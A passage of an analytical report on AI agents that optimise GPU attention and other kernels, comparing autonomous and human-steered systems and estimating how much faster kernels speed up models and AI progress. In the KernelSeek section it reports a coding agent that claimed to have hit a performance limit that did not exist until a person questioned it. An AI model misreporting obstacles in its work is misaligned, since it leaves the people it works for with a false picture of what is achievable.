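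The gain is as large as AVO's best lead over FA4, and it took a similar amount of GPU time. Eight agents used 192 GPU-hours, compared with 168 for AVO if its search ran on one B200. But the SAP agents had an easier task. They started from FA4's finished code, whereas AVO's agent used half of its 40 versions to catch up with the experts. FA4 was also much slower than cuDNN on the longer column sequences, and the new kernel mainly closed that gap. AVO had to beat a version of cuDNN that was already faster than FA4 on causal attention.

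The SAP agents had their own light harness, in which a benchmark compared each change with the original FA4 in five paired runs and a script restarted agents that stopped. All eight agents could read a shared log of results. Half received ordered lists of ideas and half could explore freely, and the agents with lists found most of the improvements. This fits the other evidence that direction helps, although each group had only four agents.

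AVO's agent gained 2.1% on non-causal attention by moving registers between warps. The same idea made no difference for the SAP agents, and *Ask, Don't Equip* reports neutral or negative results for it in another search, so its effect seems to depend on the rest of the kernel, as NVIDIA's explanation implies. When the SAP researchers merged changes from several agents into one kernel, the individual gains disappeared. Sharing changes seemed to help in NVIDIA's test with eight lineages, perhaps because each agent could adapt what it borrowed and test it again.

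### Short questions from a person

After their autonomous agent stalled, the Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon researchers kept its tests and removed most of the rest. A person then steered an ordinary coding agent, mainly with short messages. The person sent 40 messages, 17 of them questions, and wrote no code. The researchers call the result KernelSeek. On the same 26 configurations and machine, its kernel reached 0.96 times FA3's speed after 21 hours and 1.13 times after 68 hours, which included a break of nearly 27 hours.

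The person asked which configurations were pulling down the average. The agent made a table and found that three head dimensions were still using a slow fallback that ran at about 1% of FA3's speed. Fixing this raised the average from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours. Later, the agent claimed to have reached a limit. The person asked why FA3 could do better under the same rules, and the agent found an unnecessary operation outside the kernel that added 2 to 5 microseconds to each call. Removing it raised the average from 1.02 to 1.13.

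*Ask, Don't Equip* concludes that autonomous agents lack direction rather than information. Every large gain it reports followed a question that made the agent look somewhere new or doubt a supposed limit. The agent could have made the necessary measurements all along.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They ran each approach only once. KernelSeek's agent had already spent two days on a similar kernel. Some of its sessions ran in Cursor, a coding tool whose logs didn't record the model, so the two agents may have used different models. The person also had expertise in computer systems, which helps someone know what to ask. The whole project's 162 human messages included more instructions (58) than questions (44).

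The researchers have since written 101 general questions that an agent could ask itself, but they haven't tested whether this works as well as human steering. So far, KernelSeek's result is evidence only for human steering.

### A search loop in AVO's style

The same researchers also ran their agent in an evolutionary loop modeled on AVO to speed up a B200 prefill kernel. In each generation, the agent tried several changes, and a second agent reviewed the results and wrote the next directions as questions. The first generation raised the kernel from 0.29 to 0.68 times FA4's speed. Three more generations brought it to 0.78, where it stopped improving.

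A person then asked what was taking the time. The agent profiled the whole call instead of just the kernel, and found that the program was waiting while it copied data from the GPU to the CPU. Those copies accounted for the remaining gap. The kernel already ran in fewer cycles than FA4.

The loop had produced a fast kernel but hadn't examined the code that launches it. Finding such copies would help less on AVO's benchmark, since one took about 38 microseconds and AVO's test inputs take 400 to 5,300. The loop also ran for only four generations, whereas AVO's agent explored 500 directions.

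KernelSeek's final Blackwell kernel covers far more cases than AVO's, including decode and batches with texts of different lengths. On average, it is 1.46 times as fast as FA4 but only 1.07 times as fast as the fastest available kernel, because cuDNN was the strongest competitor in 92 of the 124 test cases that FA4 also supports. Part of the speedup over FA4 comes from six decode cases in which FA4 was 4.5 to 9.9 times slower, and without them the average falls to 1.37. On very short inputs, much of the measured gain comes from the time FA4 takes to launch its kernel.

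On long texts without special features, the case closest to AVO's main test, KernelSeek's kernel ran at 88 to 92% of FA4's speed. It performed the same matrix multiplications as FA4 but took a third more cycles because its warps waited at barriers twice as often. AVO's agent had worked on this kind of delay. AVO's kernel at least matched FA4 on long texts, so it is probably faster than KernelSeek's there.

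### More substantial human help

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma et al., 2026) describes how Baidu's team used agents in a 2026 kernel-writing contest. People collected reference code and wrote optimization guides for the agents, then decided which versions to keep. When progress stopped, they switched models or programming languages. The agents mainly used GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, the team also ran LoongFlow, an autonomous system that always plans, writes and summarizes in that order.

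| Speed relative to the contest baseline | Agents with human help | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Selecting tokens for sparse attention | 18.05 | 3.81 |
| GatedDeltaNet, prefill | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| GatedDeltaNet, decode | 1.12 | 0.83 |

The agents with human help wrote the faster kernel every time, by factors of 1.35 to 13.25. The very large numbers for sparse attention are due more to a slow baseline than to the agents. The JustGoal researchers point out that the contest's baseline copies its inputs together on every call, which makes it far slower than the library kernel it uses.

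Human help may explain only part of the difference between the columns. The autonomous searches evaluated only 10 to 40 candidates each, and 10 for GatedDeltaNet prefill, where the gap was widest. A longer search or a better autonomous agent could have narrowed the gap.

Human approval also didn't prevent errors. The team's kernel for selecting tokens passed the usual three random tests but later failed 3 of 200 trials on one input. At that failure rate, three trials have only a 4% chance of revealing the problem.

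*D2K-Bench* tests the effect of expert advice with better controls. Li and colleagues ran each model with and without a written explanation of the expert's design, keeping everything else the same. The explanation covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but included no code. For the three models that solved every task both with and without it, the explanation raised the average speedup from 1.69 to 2.49.

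| Model | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |

The advice helped Opus 4.8 the most, by 67%, and brought it level with the experts' 2.33. Astra gained 24% even though it was already ahead of the experts. The two weakest models gained the least, perhaps because they couldn't carry out the designs.

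These results don't fit well with KernelSeek's claim that agents already have enough information, although the two kinds of information were different. The stalled Snowflake agent received general documentation and extracts from other kernels, while the models in *D2K-Bench* received a working design for the exact task. AVO's agent had something similar in FA4's source code, so that code may have helped it considerably in the main run.

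### How far the results can be compared with AVO's

The speedups in these studies can't be compared directly, because the baselines and GPUs differ. One is a factor of 1.13 over FA3 on an H200 and another is 1.18 over FA4 on a B200, while a factor of 29 over an inefficient baseline may represent less progress than either. The timing methods differ too. KernelSeek's times include launching the kernel, so removing a delay there counts as a speedup, but the same improvement might not show up in JustGoal's times, which include only time on the GPU.

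Comparisons within one study avoid these problems, but most use only a single run of each setup. Findings that recur across many tasks are better supported. In *D2K-Bench*, for example, expert advice helped all five models.

One kernel allows a rough comparison across studies. NVIDIA and Baidu both worked on the same mixture-of-experts operation on a B200, apparently with the same 19 inputs. Shui and colleagues report an average of 286 microseconds for agents with human help and 1,743 for LoongFlow. AVO's kernel took 327 after 24 hours, and even the version of AVO without a supervisor reached 484. If the averages are comparable, AVO's kernel took about 14% longer than the one made with human help, a much smaller gap than the sixfold difference between Baidu's two kernels. Baidu's agents also used Opus 4.6 for part of their work, so a newer model doesn't explain their lead. The systems called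 "autonomous" are very different from each other, and a result for one doesn't carry over to the rest.

NVIDIA found that AVO's kernels were much slower without its supervisor, which fits the experience with KernelSeek. AVO's automatic supervisor and a person working with KernelSeek each interrupted the main agent when its approach had stopped producing improvements, and left the rest of the work to the agent.

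JustGoal suggests that newer models may need such interruptions less. Fable 5.1 abandoned Triton and later switched to Blackwell's tensor core instructions without a supervisor. NVIDIA measured the supervisor's effect with Opus 4.6, which is at least three model releases older, so the supervisor might add much less with a newer model. Running AVO with Fable 5.1, with and without the supervisor, would test this.

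## What a faster kernel adds to AI progress

AVO is an example of AI improving the systems it runs on, because a language model sped up attention, which language models depend on. If better software leads to better models, and those models write better software, progress could accelerate. Chen and colleagues timed only kernels, but a simple calculation shows roughly how much faster a complete model would run.

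### From one kernel to a complete model

A faster kernel saves time only while the GPU is running that kernel. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the effect on the whole program. If one part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast.

Suppose, for illustration, that attention takes 30% of a model's running time. AVO's largest lead over FA4, 10.5%, would reduce that to 27.15% of the original total. With everything else unchanged, the model would take 97.15% of its original time, making it 2.9% faster. A 3% lead, close to AVO's average over FA4 on 80 input shapes, would make the model 0.9% faster.

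| Attention's share of running time | Kernel 3% faster | Kernel 10.5% faster | Kernel 35% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 1.8% | 6.0% | 18.4% |

The last column shows the largest speedup that further work on dense attention could bring on the same chip, because a perfect kernel could beat AVO's peak throughput by only 35%. If attention takes 30% of the runtime, the whole model could become at most 8.4% faster.

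Attention takes a larger share of prefill time when texts are long. On A100s, Qwen2.5-32B spent 8.2% of its prefill time on attention at 8,192 tokens. If attention time per token grows in proportion to text length and the other layers' time per token stays constant, the share rises to about 26% at 32,768 tokens and 59% at 131,072. The share may be higher on a B200, where matrix multiplication has sped up more than the exponentials in the softmax.

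AVO's lead over FA4 is small on very long texts. Qwen2.5-32B uses GQA, and on batches of texts with 65,536 or more tokens, AVO's GQA kernel was only 1.1 to 1.3% faster than FA4 on average. If attention takes 59% of prefill time, that speeds up prefill by 0.6 to 0.8%.

Gains this small can still be worth having. A company that spends $1 billion a year on GPUs would save about $9 million from a 0.9% speedup, probably far more than it costs to run an agent for a week.

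### Decode and training

AVO's attention kernels cover only the forward pass, and the agent tuned them on prefill. If half of a server's attention time goes to decode, the gain is about half as large. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prefill kernel can fail to speed up decode in practice. The kernel expects many queries at once, but decode has a single new query and a long store of earlier keys and values, so the model either uses its old code for decode or runs the new code without any benefit.

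Training also needs the backward pass, which takes about 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass. If attention takes 30% of training time, and time is proportional to operations, the forward pass of attention takes 0.30 / 3.5 = 8.6% of training time. Making that part 10.5% faster speeds up training by 0.8%, and making it 3% faster speeds it up by 0.25%.

Google reported a similar saving in May 2025, before AVO existed. Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications in the kernels used to train Gemini. The kernels became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, those kernels must have taken only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also cut the engineering work from months to days, which may have been as valuable to Google as the shorter training time.

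### CAKE and its contributions to FlashInfer

In *CAKE*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed agent-written kernels further toward actual use. Their system, from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, shares two developers with AVO, Zihao Ye and Tianqi Chen. AVO's agent writes CUDA and PTX directly, so it may discover a missing barrier only when a kernel hangs or gives wrong results. CAKE's agent uses a special language to state each warp's role, what memory it uses and where it waits for other warps. The compiler works out details such as memory addresses.

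A candidate then goes through several steps:

1. The compiler checks it for mistakes in synchronization, memory use and hardware rules, and reports where each problem is.
2. A cost model estimates the speed of the remaining candidates and ranks them.
3. The best ones run on a GPU, where the system tests their output, times them and profiles them.
4. If the same kind of failure keeps occurring, agents add a new check or operation to the compiler, test it on existing kernels and submit it for human approval.

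Ye and colleagues tested this on a kernel for k-means, a method that sorts data points into clusters. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels either in CAKE's language or directly in CUDA and PTX. After 80 million tokens, the median kernel from CAKE ran at 1.144 times the speed of a tuned baseline, compared with 0.928 for the kernels written directly. There were only three runs of each kind, and the best direct run reached 1.151, so the ranges overlap.

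The team has proposed four changes to FlashInfer, the library of expert-written kernels that AVO also competed against:

| Kernel | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention (a kind of linear attention), prefill | 2.05 times as fast as the official kernel |
| Kimi Delta Attention, decode | 1.14 times as fast as FlashInfer's kernel |
| Multiplication of small matrices | 18 to 23% less time |
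| Fused mixture-of-experts layer | 4.0 to 6.2 times as fast per call |

The mixture-of-experts speedup depends on what the timer includes. If the timer counts only time on the GPU, the new kernel is 1.17 to 1.22 times as fast as the old code. The larger figures also include savings from simpler memory handling and from launching two operations instead of five. A model that already launches its kernels efficiently would gain much less than those figures suggest.

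Ye and colleagues also tested the small matrix multiplications in a complete model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B. They ran it in SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users. On one GPU, with 128 requests at a time, the model produced up to 7.6% more output per second. When the model was split across four GPUs, any difference was within measurement noise.

The 7.6% gain is surprisingly large. It means about 7.1% less time for the same output, so a kernel that takes 18 to 23% less time would have to account for 31 to 39% of the original running time to produce the whole gain. That seems high for small matrix multiplications, especially since the four GPUs also spend time exchanging results, which a faster kernel doesn't shorten. Part of the gain may come from shorter gaps between kernels, because some versions of the kernel can start before the previous one has finished.

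### Speedups that shrink in a complete model

In *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), several researchers behind KernelSeek tested this on a larger scale. They broke 47 model architectures into 384 tasks and compared the agents' kernels with those companies actually use. Five agents worked on the kernels of 11 models, including models for language, image recognition and protein structure prediction. The work took 6,900 agent-hours and 42 billion tokens.

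Four of the five agents wrote kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the originals, depending on the agent and the type of task. Complete models using the new kernels ran on average 0.96 to 1.25 times as fast as before, across all five agents. The gains were largest where the new kernels accounted for most of the running time, as in YOLOv10, an object detection model that ran 2.2 times as fast. Language model serving stayed within 6% of its original speed.

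Correctness was a bigger problem than speed. The researchers put each agent's successful kernels into the models without changes, and only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly. The failures were usually caused by crashes on input shapes that the kernel tests hadn't included, or by conflicts with the software that compiles the model. The researchers measured the average speedups above after removing the faulty kernels.

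When the researchers combined large modules with the same agent's smaller kernels, 37% of the large modules that had worked before gave wrong results. Letting the agents rewrite the large modules using the finished smaller kernels raised the number of correct modules from 45 to 80.

These tests also show a benefit of a specialized harness that doesn't appear when kernels are tested in isolation. MIT's Kernel Design Agents and plain Claude Code used the same Claude model. Claude Code's kernels were at least as fast on average in isolation, but even after the faulty ones were removed, it had working kernels for only 6 of the 11 models, compared with all 11 for the MIT harness. Their speedups in complete models were similar, at 1.09 and 1.13.

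Oliaro and colleagues left out evolutionary systems because of their cost, so they have no result for AVO. AVO's kernel might cause fewer problems than most because attention has a well-defined interface, but batches of texts with different lengths could still cause some.

Even a correct kernel can slow a model down. Zeng and colleagues had an agent try to speed up a layer of an image model. The new layer ran faster in its own test but made the full model slower. The test loaded fresh data from the GPU's main memory each time, and the agent optimized for that delay. The delay didn't occur in the full model, because the previous layer had just left the data in the cache.

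### Why some complete models gain more

Some companies and researchers report much larger improvements to complete models. AMD's *GEAK v4* describes an agent that raised serving throughput by 42 to 96% on three language models. But AMD reports an average speedup of only 1.33 times for what it calls "head kernels", apparently the most time-consuming ones. Speeding up every kernel in a model by that much would raise throughput by only 33%, so the kernels in those three models must have improved by more than the average, or the agent also changed other parts of the serving software.

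The size of a speedup also depends on the baseline. Zeng and colleagues made Qwen3-32B run 2.55 times as fast on an H100 as it did in PyTorch's plain mode, which runs each operation separately. Their attention kernels were competitive with FlashAttention in some cases and slower in others.

SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, reports the same pattern for whole serving systems. Its agents write the scheduler and memory management as well as the kernels. The resulting system only matched vLLM and SGLang, the standard serving programs, on a common, heavily optimized setup, but was 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on less common ones.

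AVO's results on other kernels showed this too, with a fourfold gain on one form of linear attention and a few percent on ordinary attention. The common setups matter most for AI progress as a whole, because the largest companies run most of their work on software that specialists have already tuned. Agents may make a bigger difference for new architectures, because their first kernels are often slow and can make a promising design look worse than it is.

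### Faster operations and fewer operations

A faster kernel increases the number of useful operations a GPU performs per second, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations finishes sooner but still takes the same number of operations. Forecasts of AI progress often refer to "algorithmic progress", which instead reduces the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability, for example through a better architecture or better training data.

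*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how a company could calculate algorithmic progress. In its hypothetical example, the company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model's performance. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. A faster attention kernel wouldn't change any of these numbers.

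Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

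Kernel gains can be converted to the same scale, since a company can use the time it saves for more training. At a sixfold gain per year, a training speedup of 0.8% is worth

ln(1.008) / ln(6) ≈ 0.0044 years,

or less than two days of algorithmic progress. Even the 2.9% from the first example is worth only about six days. Many such gains could come in one year, but it would take about 60 of them at 2.9% each to match a year of algorithmic progress.

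Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Faster kernels therefore help algorithmic progress indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments on the same GPUs. They help more when research is limited by compute than when it is limited by ideas or staff.

### The case for a growing effect

One argument for taking AVO's result seriously is that agents can improve many kernels at once. If agents made every kernel in a model 3% faster, the whole model would run 3% faster, more than three times the gain from attention alone in the 30% example. Four rounds of such gains would make the model 12.6% faster, as long as the kernels had not reached the hardware's limits.

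Agents could also save time whenever a new generation of GPUs comes out. *Ask, Don't Equip* notes that each rewrite of FlashAttention was reported to be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the last. If attention takes 30% of a model's running time, making it 1.5 times as fast speeds up the whole model by 11%. If an agent could deliver that kernel three months earlier, users would have the 11% speedup for those three months, much more than the 2.9% from AVO's kernel.

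CAKE's kernel for Kimi Delta Attention is better evidence than AVO that an agent could do this. AVO's agent could read FA4's code, whereas CAKE's agent could time the official kernel but not read its code, and it still wrote one about twice as fast. Ye and colleagues also report a backward attention kernel 4.7% faster than FA4's on one input shape, but the agent was allowed to read FA4 in that case.

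Experts may spend some of the time that agents save them on checking the agents' work. Engineers at the software company Databricks built an agent system that made individual kernels of a Qwen model 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as those in vLLM. They published no figure for the whole model. Li, Khudia and Jin write in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* that new kernels are easy to produce and that the system progresses only as fast as they can verify them. Some apparent speedups came from compiled code left over from earlier attempts, or from comparisons in which the two kernels did different amounts of work. Specialists are still needed to catch such errors, but they can use one good set of tests for many kernels.

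### The case that kernels are a special case

The other reading is that kernel work suits agents unusually well, so success at it is weak evidence about the rest of AI research. An agent can check whether a kernel matches a reference and measure its speed within seconds, so it can try hundreds of ideas in a week and discard most of them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found much weaker results on tasks without such a score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt does little harm in kernel work, where the next test exposes a slow kernel,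 but a weak first attempt at a research report can become the final version.

Research on training methods lies between these two cases. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text after training, but fast trial and error works much less well here because the results may depend on the size of the model. Davidson gives a made-up example in which a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. An agent that tested it only at the small scale might reject it, and a test at the large scale would take 100,000 times as many operations.

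Still, engineers can also get quick numerical feedback by measuring the speed of data loading, scheduling or communication between GPUs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, such as deciding which experiments to run. AVO's result is good evidence about the parts of engineering that have a reliable test, but weak evidence about research, because NVIDIA's staff chose the problem and wrote the test.

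### Looking for an effect on overall progress

If AI were already speeding up AI research substantially, models should eventually start improving faster. Anthropic's models do seem to have done so in late 2025, but the cause is disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that they began improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. On this view, both companies got the same one-time boost from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later.

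In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a burst of progress at Anthropic, including an unusually large training run and much more productive researchers. He doubts that faster research was the cause. This doesn't rule out a contribution from agents, but a gain of a few percent from better kernels would be far too small to see in data on a lab's overall progress.

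For a feedback loop, what matters is how much extra progress each increase in research effort brings. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In many models of AI progress, software improvements can accelerate without more computing hardware if r is high enough. If r is too low, improvements become harder to find so quickly that progress slows. Faster kernels alone couldn't sustain this acceleration, because the hardware limits how fast a kernel can run. But they could contribute to it by giving researchers more computing power for experiments.

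The usual estimate of r may be too high because companies have been increasing their training compute while improving their methods. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the 2025 methods at the larger 2026 scale. At the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient, matching what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. He expects the actual bias to be small and asks AI companies to publish the data needed to check.
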